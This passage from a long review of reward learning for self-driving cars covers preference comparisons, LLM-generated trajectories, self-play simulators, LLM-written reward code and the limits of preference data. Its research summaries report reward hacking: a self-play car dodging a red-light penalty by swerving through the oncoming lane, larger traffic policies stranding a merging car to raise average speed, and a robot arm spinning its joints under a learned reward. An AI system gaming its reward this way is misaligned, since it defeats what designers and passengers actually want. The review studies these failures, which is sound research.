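Muslimani and colleagues offer another remedy, Soft-TAC, which trains a reward model to maximise a smooth version of TAC. Its loss is

L = 1 − average of y · tanh(α(G(τ¹) − G(τ²)))

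where y is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 if she prefers the second, and α controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. A confidently wrong prediction costs at most 2, whereas under cross-entropy the cost keeps growing with the difference in score, so a few mistaken labels can pull the weights a long way. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α becomes very large, the best reward is the same with noisy labels as with clean ones, provided each comparison gets the wrong answer less than half the time. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, rewards trained this way captured different driving styles better than cross-entropy did. However, the proof concerns the expected loss under the noise, so it gives little protection to a learner that asks 17 questions once each.

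### Trajectories written by a language model

A list of totals describes behaviour in very little detail. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model write imagined trajectories step by step. They trained a simulated robot arm on eight tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer.

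Early in training, almost everything the arm does is a failure, and it is hard to tell which of two failures is better. On the button task, only 58 per cent of the judgements by the language model GPT-4o-mini matched those of a program with access to the true reward. Tu and colleagues therefore showed the model each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the answers conflicted. This removed more than a third of the pairs and raised agreement to 65 per cent.

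Starting from the same state, the model then wrote a better trajectory as a list of positions, such as the arm moving directly to the button and pressing it. The learner recorded the written trajectory as better than the real one. With these comparisons, agreement on pairs of real trajectories rose to 72 per cent, because the arm improved and produced trajectories that were easier to tell apart. Performance was much worse without the written trajectories. With written trajectories but no labels on real pairs, the arm often improved quickly and then became unstable.

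The written trajectories don't have to obey physics, because Tu and colleagues assume that the reward at each moment depends only on the current state. Even if the arm couldn't move as described, the comparison still teaches the learner that a pressed button is good. The policy learns what is physically possible through practice, which took 500,000 simulated steps per task. The method therefore still needs rollouts as well as imagined trajectories.

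It also supplies examples of success, which the arm lacked but a driving fleet has in plenty. A language model could presumably generate an example of a dangerous overtake too. But a robot task has an obvious goal, so "better" is easy to define. For an overtake, the learner needs to know how much risk a passenger would accept to save time, and a model that simply labels one drive as better would be supplying its own answer.

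### Judging outcomes that could not happen

No person answered any of EARS's questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is still an open question whether people can reason meaningfully about trajectories that may be physically impossible, and they propose a study with domain experts. Shi and Knox also acknowledge that non-experts may struggle with unfamiliar hypothetical cases. They suggest rounding the numbers and moving both trajectories closer to familiar ones.

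In a linear reward, shifting the features of both trajectories by the same amount doesn't change the predicted preference, because only the difference between them matters. People's preferences, however, may depend on the starting point. Losing 96 units of headway over 20 seconds could mean that the average gap falls from 30 metres to 25.2, or from 10 metres to 5.2. The passenger might accept the first for a little more speed but refuse the second for the same gain, and no single weight on headway fits both answers. A learner that always starts from 30 metres would never discover this. Asking about the same difference from two starting points would test whether the features are adequate. If they aren't, splitting headway into several features could fix the problem.

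EARS can also describe impossible drives because it draws its totals independently. For example, it could describe a drive with an average gap of zero and no collisions. A person may judge this drive as described, or she may reject it because she assumes it must involve a crash. If she rejects it for that reason, the weight on headway will also reflect her fear of crashes.

Some features also mean little until a person has experienced them. Most passengers can compare a 20-minute trip with a 25-minute one, but few know what a peak jerk of 3 metres per second cubed feels like. Learning preferences about comfort may therefore require a real or simulated ride, though imagined outcomes may be enough for time and money.

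People who see only a list of totals also can't notice what the designers forgot. Someone who watches a clip of an overtake may object because the car frightened a cyclist, even if no feature measures distance to cyclists. If she sees only imagined totals, she doesn't learn about the cyclist, so her answers can't reveal the omission. The conversation in EARS is meant to prevent such gaps, but Gemini both plays the stakeholder in that conversation and answers the comparisons from written descriptions, so the same oversight could affect both stages.

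The way a question presents an outcome may also shape the answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran three human studies to test whether people's preferences can be brought closer to those a learning method assumes by showing them quantities derived from the assumed preference model, training them on the model, or changing the wording of the question. EARS's questions contain only the quantities its reward uses, so people's answers might fit a linear reward well because the format encourages them to add up the numbers, even if they would judge an actual drive differently.

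In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, real people fill the role of stakeholder. A language model guides them through a conversation about what they want, and a second model uses the conversation to evaluate new trajectories. In studies with 30 participants, this method was 9 to 12 per cent more accurate than a version without the reflective conversation. However, the participants worked out their preferences by criticising examples of an agent's behaviour, so the method still required trajectories.

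## The view that a written reward can replace human trajectories

Learning preferences from imagined outcomes still requires someone to answer questions about them. Some engineers avoid this by writing the reward themselves, with terms for safety, progress and comfort. A policy can then learn to drive by practising in closed loop. On this view, human trajectories are not needed as examples to imitate or as material to compare.

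The view is attractive because people hardly disagree about the most important terms in the reward. For example, no one needs to compare two clips to know that a crash is worse than a delay. Practice in simulation also produces near-misses and recoveries, which are rare in recordings of careful drivers.

### A teacher trained in recorded scenes

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a system with two parts. A *teacher* policy starts from random behaviour and learns by reinforcement learning, using the positions of nearby road users, the map and the state of the traffic lights as input. A *student* then learns to plan similar trajectories from camera images alone. This division saves computation because the teacher can train without a simulator that renders realistic images.

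The team turned 922,703 scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of driving logs, into small interactive worlds. Each run starts from a recorded moment and lasts up to 22 seconds. The other traffic follows its recorded paths in half of the worlds, and in the rest it follows a simple rule that sets each vehicle's speed by the gap ahead. The simulator also occasionally makes a vehicle in front brake hard, since this is rare in the logs. Training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, which ran 196,608 worlds at once. At those settings, the teacher practised for roughly 330 years of simulated time.

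The reward at each step is

r = h + (1 − d) · (g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ / 110)

The term h is −1 for a collision. It has a base value of −2 for leaving the road and varies with speed. Either event ends the run and sets d to 1, which cancels the other terms. A single bonus, g, adds 0.5 for coming within 1.5 metres of a goal point. The six scores q run from 0 to 1 and cover lane crossing, position relative to the centreline, the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. A run has 110 steps, so these scores can add at most 1 to its total.

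Because the formula multiplies the scores, a comfortable ride can't make up for a dangerous gap. Six scores of 0.9 give a product of 0.53, and a single zero makes the product zero. In the weighted sum from the overtaking example, by contrast, enough extra speed could outweigh any loss of distance.

The formula still contains trade-offs that passengers might dispute. The car earns the same bonus of 0.5 for reaching the goal point whether it waits behind the truck or overtakes it. Arriving sooner helps only because training discounts later rewards by 1 per cent per step, which makes the bonus worth about 22 per cent more if the car arrives four seconds earlier. The value of a passenger's time therefore depends on the discount rate, a setting of the learning algorithm.

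### Scores against the human log

The nuPlan benchmark scores 15-second drives from 0 to 100 for progress, safety, compliance and comfort. The teacher averaged 93.01 over six tests. Adding a search before each action raised the average to 93.57. The search samples 64 possible actions, simulates each for a second, and replaces the teacher's usual choice only if another action looks clearly better.

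| Test scenes | Human log, recorded traffic | Teacher with search, recorded traffic | Human log, reacting traffic | Teacher with search, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.53 | 95.54 | 80.32 | 94.53 |
| Test14-hard | 85.96 | 91.13 | 68.80 | 89.15 |
| Test14-random | 94.03 | 95.93 | 75.86 | 95.12 |

With recorded traffic, the teacher averages 94.2 and the replayed human log 91.2, a lead of 3 points. Over all six tests, the human log averages 83.1, more than 10 points behind the teacher, but that gap is misleading because the replayed car can't respond when the simulated traffic reacts.

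The student learned from about 100,000 logged scenes. For each scene, the teacher produced a four-second trajectory, and the student's 64 proposals competed to match it. A second network learned to predict the components of the score used by NAVSIM, a camera-based benchmark, and chose among the proposals. The student scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, the same as the human driver, and adding 237,000 simulated scenes raised its score to 95.3.

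A smaller version of the student scored 93.92 when it learned from human trajectories and 93.61 when it learned from the teacher's. It reached 94.41 only when the team also gave the teacher alternative goals in the same scenes. That is just half a point better than with human trajectories, but it supports the claim that the log lacks useful alternatives.

The system still relies on recordings for its scenes, camera images, pedestrian paths and much of its traffic. The goal points used in training also come from recordings. They are places the human driver later reached, though the team moves some of them to a nearby lane. The teacher's reward therefore depends on where the driver went, even though the teacher doesn't copy the driver's actions. The team has also run the teacher on a small fleet in dense city traffic, and provides a video of this but no rate of takeovers or collisions.

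### Traffic made of copies

Self-play can also replace the recorded traffic with cars controlled by copies of the policy, so the traffic changes as the policy improves. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used this method at Apple to train a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, nearly 180 times the distance in the Waymo log that Baniodeh and colleagues used. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, generates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. The policy never saw human driving in training, yet it beat earlier systems on three benchmarks. The paper also reports an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

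That is more than 3 million kilometres. For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites estimates for human drivers of 800,000 kilometres per police-reported crash in the United States and 24,800 kilometres per crash in San Francisco. The definitions differ, and the simulated cars drove among copies of themselves rather than distracted or impatient people.

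*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) tests the approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a reward modelled on GIGAFLOW's. A car earns 0.25 for each waypoint and small amounts for moving, facing the right way and keeping near the lane centre. It loses reward for collisions, red lights and harsh acceleration. The penalty for hitting another vehicle is C(1 + 0.1v), where v is speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 20 metres per second, a car with C = 1 loses 3 points, but one with C = 0.1 loses only 0.3, little more than the reward for a single waypoint. The simulated traffic therefore includes both reckless and careful drivers.

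Each policy receives the weights on its reward terms as an input, so one trained policy can drive in many styles. A company could adjust the car to a passenger's preferences by changing a few weights, with no new training. But it would still have to find out which weights the passenger prefers. Sisask and colleagues set the weights to the maximum for testing.

Sisask and colleagues' two policies fell far short of GIGAFLOW's. On one set of routes in the CARLA simulator, the better one scored 30 out of 100, against 93 for GIGAFLOW's. Their models were about a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and had not trained on CARLA's maps, so this doesn't refute the original result. One policy collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW's but often broke traffic rules. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car drove around the stop line through the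 oncoming lane. The line covered only the car's own lane, so the manoeuvre carried no red-light penalty.

Most of the other red-light violations arose because CARLA defines running a red light differently. The reward had no term for stopping at stop signs. In 62 per cent of the 117 stop-sign violations, the car drove through when it had nobody to yield to, and in 14 per cent it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

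Newer systems need even less data from real roads. *TerraZero* (2026) uses self-play without demonstrations and reports a higher score than GIGAFLOW's 93.8 on nuPlan's Val14 scenes with reacting traffic. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) uses the same simulator and takes only maps from nuPlan for self-play, with no recorded trajectories, starting positions, goals or traffic. A program places the vehicles and gives each a goal 20 to 100 metres ahead. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that see simple rendered images instead of exact positions.

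A policy that practises with copies of itself can also learn habits that people don't share. If two cars meet where parked vehicles leave room for only one, the copies can learn that the car going uphill always yields, and never collide. But a human driving uphill may expect the other car to yield and drive into the gap. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may be unpredictable and unable to coordinate safely with people. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) also calls human-like behaviour a key challenge for self-play.

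*SPACeR* and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) both address this by reintroducing human driving data. The first uses a large model of traffic behaviour to reward human-like actions, and the second uses a small amount of human driving to guide self-play towards human conventions. This compromise is sensible because other road users benefit from being able to predict what a car will do, and recordings contain evidence of what they expect.

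### Rewards that a program can check

Mathematics and programming have made *verifiable rewards* popular, because a program can check whether an answer is correct. Oh (2025), in *LaViPlan*, applied the idea to a vision-language model that looks at an image of roadworks and writes a path as 20 points. The reward combines a term for the correct output format with

−log(1 + average error) − log(1 + final error)

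where each error is a distance from the path the human driver took. Oh first trained the model by imitation on 4,344 examples, then by reinforcement learning on another 1,086. On the harder, more curved paths, its average error was 4.83 per cent of the image size. The same base model had an error of 5.66 per cent after imitating all 5,430 examples.

Reinforcement learning therefore got more from the same recordings, but it did not replace them. A program can calculate this reward only because someone has already driven the road. The reward can also penalise a safe overtake, as ordinary imitation does.

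Other checks do not need a human trajectory. Yang and colleagues describe systems that use NAVSIM's combined score as the reward, which includes measures of collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. A program can use these measures to score any number of new trajectories. However, when a system is trained on the benchmark's score, a high score on that benchmark shows mainly that the training worked.

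### Reward code that a language model revises

Language models can help write the reward. In *Eureka* (2023), a model receives a task description and the environment's code, and writes several reward functions as programs. The system trains a policy on each one and measures the results with a separate *fitness function*. It then adds the best reward, its result and some reflections on it to the prompt, and the model writes a new batch. The system returns the best reward from all the rounds.

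Later systems vary how the model proposes changes. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has the model modify the best program so far. *R^2E* (2026) gives parallel proposals different roles to explore different kinds of reward. For robots that navigate among people, *EvoNav* (2026) starts from a simple reward based on earlier work. In its later stages, the model receives several performance measures after each round of training and edits the code to fix specific weaknesses.

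The trials need rollouts because a reward's code alone doesn't show how a policy will respond to it. A bonus for progress may look harmless, but a policy could learn to collect it by driving in circles. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) also says that researchers judge generated rewards by training outcomes. Testing ten candidates in each of five rounds would require 50 training runs, which would take about 44 days if they ran one after another and each took as long as Xiaomi's. Without a simulator, even the bad rewards would have to be tested with a real car on a road.

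The language model did not have these trials when it was compared with EARS. They probably help the code score higher on the fitness function. But someone has to write that function, which still requires knowing what people want. If the function ignores passengers' comfort, running more trials won't reveal the omission.

### What a high score can hide

A benchmark score is itself a written reward, and beating a human on it may only mean fitting the formula better. These are the NAVSIM results for the human driver and for Xiaomi's student with the extra simulated scenes:

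| Measure | Human driver | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Combined score | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The student outscores the human driver because it makes more progress, but it does worse on all three safety measures. In the team's examples, the human hesitates or stays stopped on a clear road while the student proceeds smoothly. Passengers might well prefer the student's driving, or they might prefer the human, whose safety scores are perfect. The team reports no passenger ratings that would show which they prefer.

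In a separate experiment, *DriveZero* added a penalty for running red lights, and the violation rate fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent. All six nuPlan scores also fell, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points, because the benchmark's score doesn't count red-light violations. A developer who chose between the two policies by score would pick the one that ran more red lights. *DriveZero* reports this conflict, but the teacher with the headline score of 93.57 trained without the penalty.

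### How much risk a reward permits

Most of the older driving rewards that Knox and colleagues tested score a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked. A second test asks how much risk each reward permits. It finds the chance of success p at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

The crash again happens halfway through the trip. Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres per collision and compared the results with estimates for American drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

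The same test applies to Xiaomi's reward. Suppose a parked car gets full marks on all six quality scores. Ignoring the discount, it gets 1 for a full run, a successful drive gets 1.5, and a drive that crashes halfway gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The reward passes the first test because the crash scores well below parking. But the break-even p is 0.75, so driving scores as well as parking on average even if one run in four ends in a crash. At 36 kilometres an hour, that is about one crash every 800 metres. If the parked car got less than full marks, driving would break even at a higher crash rate.

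A drive that reaches the goal without a collision still scores highest, and the teacher usually manages one, so the low collision penalty doesn't mean that the trained car crashes that often. The low penalty matters when the car has to choose between risk and progress, for example when the only way past a truck is through a short gap.

Knox and colleagues consider a practical defence of low crash penalties, which is that a car that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty is too high. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either approach keeps the final reward in line with the risk people accept.

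Knox and colleagues also object to tuning rewards by trial and error, because a reward that works with one algorithm and a short training run may fail with another algorithm or a longer run. The objection applies whether an engineer or a language model revises the reward. Knox and colleagues accept such changes when the observed behaviour has taught the designer something about the task itself, such as a missing objective.

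### More capable policies and misspecified rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) tested what happens when a policy improves but its reward stays slightly wrong. For simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and for an Atari game, they wrote a "true" reward and one or more flawed substitutes, with nine substitutes in all. They trained policies on the substitutes and scored them on the true rewards, varying the policy's size and, in some tasks, its training time or the precision of its actions.

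In one traffic task, the true reward favours short journeys and the substitute favours a high average speed. Small policies let a car merge onto the motorway, but larger ones stop it on the slip road so that it doesn't slow the others. In an invented example, 20 cars travel at 30 metres per second, and a merging car would bring everyone, itself included, to 28. If it stays on the slip road, the average over all 21 cars is 28.6, so the substitute reward is higher even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

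Five of the nine substitutes led to worse results on the true reward as policies grew more capable, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. A developer who tests a reward on small policies may get no warning of the drop. The true and substitute rewards also had a strong positive correlation in most cases, which is another reason not to treat a high score on a rank correlation such as TAC as proof that a reward is safe to train on.

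Defenders of written rewards can partly reply that four substitutes did not cause this kind of failure. By Pan and colleagues' classification, only one of the four rewards with the wrong weights failed, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places. With so few cases the pattern is tentative, but it suggests that a designer who includes the right quantities can get some weights wrong without causing such a failure. The pattern also limits what comparisons can add, since they help most with weights and least with quantities nobody thought to include.

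Policies have exploited learned rewards too, in cases listed by Pan and colleagues that include the endless Pong rallies in Christiano and colleagues' experiment. An engineer can read a written reward, notice that it omits red lights and add them, but finding the same omission in a neural network is harder.

That reply works best for faults that people can name. Yang and colleagues point out that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a lane change is natural or a car yields at the right moment, and that developers therefore often combine them with learned rewards. One system they describe, DriveCritic, trains a vision-language model on people's comparisons to evaluate driving. Written rules can then reject drives with crashes or red-light violations, and people need to compare only the drives that pass. A policy trained by self-play can generate those drives in simulation, where its weights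 on speed and caution are easy to vary.

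## The view that more trajectories would not reveal what people want

A policy trained by self-play could supply as many drives as people have time to watch and compare. Sceptics argue that a learner with unlimited trajectories could still arrive at the wrong reward, because behaviour and comparisons express people's wishes too poorly. This objection goes further than the observation that many rewards fit the same demonstrations, because it applies to comparisons too.

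### Driving and being driven

Inverse reinforcement learning treats the way a person drives as evidence of what she wants from a car. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested that assumption on 15 students. Each student drove for 15 to 20 minutes in a simulator with a projected road, a steering wheel and pedals. In a later session, each rode as a passenger while the simulated car performed four tasks in four styles: the student's own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one.

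The students didn't know that one of the styles was theirs. In a pilot, some people had recognised their own jerky steering, so the researchers smoothed the recordings and changed the scenery. After each task, the students rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also calculated how defensive each style was from measurements such as the distance to other cars and the speed at junctions.

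On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task. Only two of the four tasks showed a significant difference when taken separately: a left turn at traffic lights, and a task close to the overtaking case, with a slow car ahead and another coming up fast in the next lane.

Most of the students nevertheless thought they were choosing their own style. Depending on the task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they judged closest to their own, but 46 to 67 per cent failed to identify which style was theirs. This was better than chance, since guessing among four styles would fail 75 per cent of the time. One participant, watching their own drive, remarked that it left more room than they would have.

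The study is small, and its statistical test treats about 60 choices by 15 people as independent. The screen gave no sensation of motion, which may have dulled the sense of speed. People may also call a style their own because they like it. But later work suggests the same conclusion. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, only some drivers preferred a car that drove as they did, and most favoured a passive style that adapts to traffic. *MAVERIC* (2023) cites earlier research in which aggressive drivers preferred defensive driving even more strongly than others did.

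More recordings of someone's driving would not show how she wants to be driven, but comparisons can, because she judges the drive as a passenger. The second session of the experiment collected this kind of feedback and revealed a preference that the recordings had missed. Basu and colleagues conclude that learners need input besides demonstrations. Demonstrations could still serve as a starting point. *MAVERIC* proposes a car that can drive more or less aggressively than its user, so a few ratings might be enough to find the right adjustment. But one adjustment per person probably won't be enough, since the gap between the students' own style and their preferred style varied significantly with the task. On one task, the average choice was even more aggressive than the students' own driving, though the difference was not significant.

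### High accuracy and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied a different weakness, that of comparisons, on simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They took a policy trained on a known reward and mixed in random actions, from none to 100 per cent, to produce trajectories of varying quality. A program then used the true reward to compare every pair. Sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from each set, then trained a new policy on that reward.

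These are the shares of attempts in which the new policy succeeded, next to those for a policy trained on the true reward:

| Task | 40 trajectories | 120 trajectories | 324 trajectories | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point with a two-jointed arm | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 0% | 0.3% | 1% | 97% |
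| Make a two-legged robot run | 40% | 65% | 33% | 86% |

With the largest set, the learned rewards for the first three tasks correctly predicted between 93 and 98 per cent of held-out comparisons, so they would all have passed the usual check.

More data improved the learned rewards for feeding and, despite the success rates, for running. With the smallest dataset, the learned reward for running scored the poor policy it had produced above the good one. With the largest, it scored the good policy far higher, so Tien and colleagues attribute the 33 per cent success rate mainly to a failure to train the policy well. The true reward for running depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network could observe directly.

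The errors in reaching and scratching persisted. The reaching arm folded up and spun. Fast joint movement was correlated with slightly higher scores in the training data, so the learned reward favoured speed, and the policy moved the joints far faster than in that data. This is *causal confusion*, in which the learned reward relies on something that merely accompanies what people want.

A driving log could cause the same confusion. Suppose that, in every recorded pair, the drive that keeps one more unit of distance also spends one more unit of time in the right-hand lane. The passenger cares only about distance, with a weight of 2. A learner can infer from her answers that the two weights add up to 2, but not how to divide the total. If it penalises large weights, it will assign 1 to each. It will then calculate no loss from trading a unit of distance for a unit of time in the right-hand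 lane, although the passenger would lose 2 points.

### More of the same or something different

Between the smallest and largest sets, the number of trajectories grows eightfold and the number of comparisons 67-fold, but the variety grows much less, because every trajectory comes from the same policy with random actions mixed in. In the feeding task, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front. A reward for moving in that direction therefore predicted the comparisons well, but it also favoured carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A few labelled trajectories behind the head might correct this, whereas thousands more approaches from the front would do little. The error is much like the one in the cruise-control log, and it supports the case for collecting different trajectories.

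The scratching task is better evidence for the sceptics. A successful scratch requires contact near the itch, far enough from the previous contact, without too much force. Tien and colleagues tried more data, a larger network, error-free labels and removing irrelevant inputs, and made sure that the inputs contained all the information the true reward depends on, but the policy still failed. Performance rose sharply only when they added an input that recorded whether a scratch had taken place. For driving, the equivalent might be an input that records whether the car has cut in too closely in front of another, instead of requiring the network to infer this from positions and speeds.

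Missing inputs caused similar failures. When the reward network for feeding could not observe the food, success fell from 97 to 4 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy that also could not observe the food succeeded 99 per cent of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information was needed to learn the right reward but not to perform the task.

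Tien and colleagues tested whether fresh rollouts would expose such errors, as they should in principle. In each of 50 rounds, they added ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled them and continued training both the reward and the policy. The learned reward still predicted comparisons very well, but the policy still performed badly. The test, which they describe as preliminary, counts against relying on an online loop to repair every fault. In another test, where slightly under 3 per cent of the labels were wrong, a larger set of comparisons appeared to make the policy worse. All of these results come from simulated robots and labels generated by a program, so they show what can go wrong in driving but not how often it would.

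A more promising remedy is to ask people why they prefer one trajectory. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) represents trajectories and written reasons in the same numerical space, and uses each reason as a direction in that space to help identify which differences between two trajectories explain the preference. If the passenger says she chose a drive because it kept further back, the learner can give the whole weight of 2 to distance and none to the lane. The paper reports significantly less causal confusion than the best existing methods. This supports part of the sceptics' point, since the improvement comes from richer labels instead of more trajectories. The method also depends on people knowing their reasons, and many of the students in the simulator could not recognise their own driving.

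### An order without strengths

Even perfect comparisons leave out how much better one option is. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) studies the consequences for language models. It assumes that a model has already learned a set of strategies for answering questions, and that further training only determines which strategy it uses for which question. A labeller sees two answers to the same question and says which is better. The paper also assumes that the labels are unlimited and free of error, and that the learner can request any comparison.

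They prove that this is still not enough. For any starting model and learning method, a person could hold values for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The proof treats questions as voters and strategies as candidates. An election that records only rankings can likewise pick a candidate who does much less good overall than another would.

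In the overtaking case, suppose the car cannot tell whether the driver coming up behind is paying attention. The driver is attentive two times out of three. Overtaking is worth 1 point more than waiting if the driver is attentive and 4 points less if the driver is distracted. Overtaking therefore loses two thirds of a point on average, so the car should wait. If the loss with a distracted driver were only 1 point, overtaking would gain a third of a point on average, and the car should overtake. A passenger who knows whether the driver is attentive would give the same answers in both cases, preferring to overtake when the driver is attentive and to wait otherwise. The learner therefore cannot work out which policy is right from such answers, however many it collects.

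Comparisons particularly undervalue strategies that are rarely the best but never disastrous. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a language model that checks its own reasoning for mistakes. They selected pairs of correct answers to 50 questions, one with checking and one without, and used another language model as the labeller. It chose the answer without checking in a substantial majority of cases, since the checking had turned out to be unnecessary. Slowing down beside a parked van in case a child runs out is a similar strategy. On almost every drive no child appears, and someone comparing the clips may well prefer the car that did not slow down.

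### Whether the limit applies to driving

Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, the split of votes between labellers reveals some of the missing information about strength of preference. Zhao and colleagues reply that it is hard to verify that people's errors follow this pattern. In another version of the model, an option's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. Scores of 1 and 2 then produce the same split of votes as scores of 10 and 20, and Zhao and colleagues prove that their negative result still holds.

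The severity of very bad outcomes is hard to infer from votes, even under the usual form. If a crash is 10 points worse than waiting, about one vote in 22,000 goes to the crash. If it is 100 points worse, practically none do. Any realistic set of labels would be unanimous in both cases, so a researcher could not tell from it whether the crash was 10 or 100 points worse.

Two of the proof's assumptions fit driving fairly well. A car often cannot distinguish situations that call for different manoeuvres, because its sensors don't show whether another driver is distracted. People also usually compare manoeuvres that start from the same traffic situation, just as the labellers compare answers to the same question.

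The proof also allows the value of each answer to be unrelated to the value of any other, which fits driving less well. If a collision has the same weight wherever it happens, the learner can find that weight from other comparisons. It could ask whether the passenger prefers 1,000 trips with one collision among them or 1,000 trips that each take half a minute longer. Her choice gives only an ordering, but it bounds how bad a collision is in units of time. Comparisons that trade one feature against another can therefore recover much of the strength of preference that comparisons of single drives leave out. The proof's limit applies more strongly when the reward has no shared features or when the important ones are missing.

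People can also say directly how strong their preferences are. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a few numerical judgements keep the loss within a constant factor, and suggest that labellers could flag especially bad answers. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks people how much of a fixed budget they would pay for a better answer, and reports that training on these amounts brought language models closer to people's preferences. Passengers could answer similar questions in minutes or money. Waymo's ratings are already numerical, but their small fixed deductions cannot express how much worse a collision is than needless braking.

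### What labellers expect of the car

A person comparing two clips may also consider whether the car could repeat what it did. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, using pairs of simulated driving clips. Both clips in a pair showed the same route for the same length of time, but one drive was faster and the other more cautious. All the driving was legal. In one pair, the car stayed behind a slow vehicle in one clip and successfully overtook it in the other.

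Before the comparisons, one group of participants watched a video in which the car obeyed the law and overtook safely. A second group watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. The researchers recruited 259 people, excluded those who failed attention and quality checks, and analysed 46 in each group. Each person judged 15 pairs, but the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

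People who had watched the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had watched the safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the chance that the person who saw the crash leans further towards caution is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

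The crash may also have made people more cautious about driving in general, not only about this car. Participants who saw it described the car's abilities less favourably in written comments, which supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out general caution.

Such beliefs can mislead a learner about what people value. Suppose a successful overtake is worth 2 points more than waiting, and a collision is 500 points worse than waiting. If a passenger thinks the car crashes in one in 100 overtakes, overtaking is worth about 3 points less than waiting, and she prefers to wait. If she thinks it crashes in one in 10,000, overtaking is worth nearly 2 points more, and she prefers to overtake. Her values are the same in both cases. But the clip shows a safe overtake, so a learner that considers only the clip will conclude from her preference for waiting that she puts more weight on distance.

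Dandekar and colleagues argue that labellers should judge according to what the car will be able to do after training. They tested this on a grid with a goal and two cliff squares, where the agent could move at random and a program supplied the labels based on an assumed rate of random moves. For an agent that never moved at random, the average return was 7.9 when the labels were based on the correct rate and 3.5 when they were based on half the moves being random. For an agent that moved at random half the time, labels based on the correct rate gave −7.4. Labels based on no random moves gave −8.5, because the agent learned to walk close to the cliffs. But when the agent moved at random 10 per cent of the time, labels based on no random moves produced a better return than labels based on the correct rate.

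As a remedy, they suggest telling labellers about the car's known limits and showing them representative clips of its current driving between rounds of training. Clips chosen to make the car look good would bias the labellers' answers. Representative clips require fresh rollouts, which are hard to obtain on a road, but far fewer are needed than for training a policy. A modest number of representative trajectories can therefore correct some of the error in the labels.

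### How soon further questions stop helping

If the main faults lie in the features, the form of the labels and people's beliefs, collecting more comparisons of the same kind should soon stop helping. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence of this in *Value Alignment Verification*. They wanted a short list of comparisons that would test whether an automated car's reward agrees with a person's.

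An algorithm constructs the test by first collecting the person's comparisons of trajectories and then discarding questions whose answers follow from the others. For example, someone who waits in the original overtaking case has a ratio of speed weight to distance weight below 2.4, so a question that would only show the ratio to be below 3 is redundant.

The simulated road came from earlier work by Sadigh and colleagues. A program with hidden weights answered 10, 25, 50 or 100 questions, and tests built from those answers were used to classify other sets of weights as aligned or misaligned. Accuracy improved with more answers, but only minimally beyond 50. The best tests made no mistakes, and one needed only six of the 100 questions.

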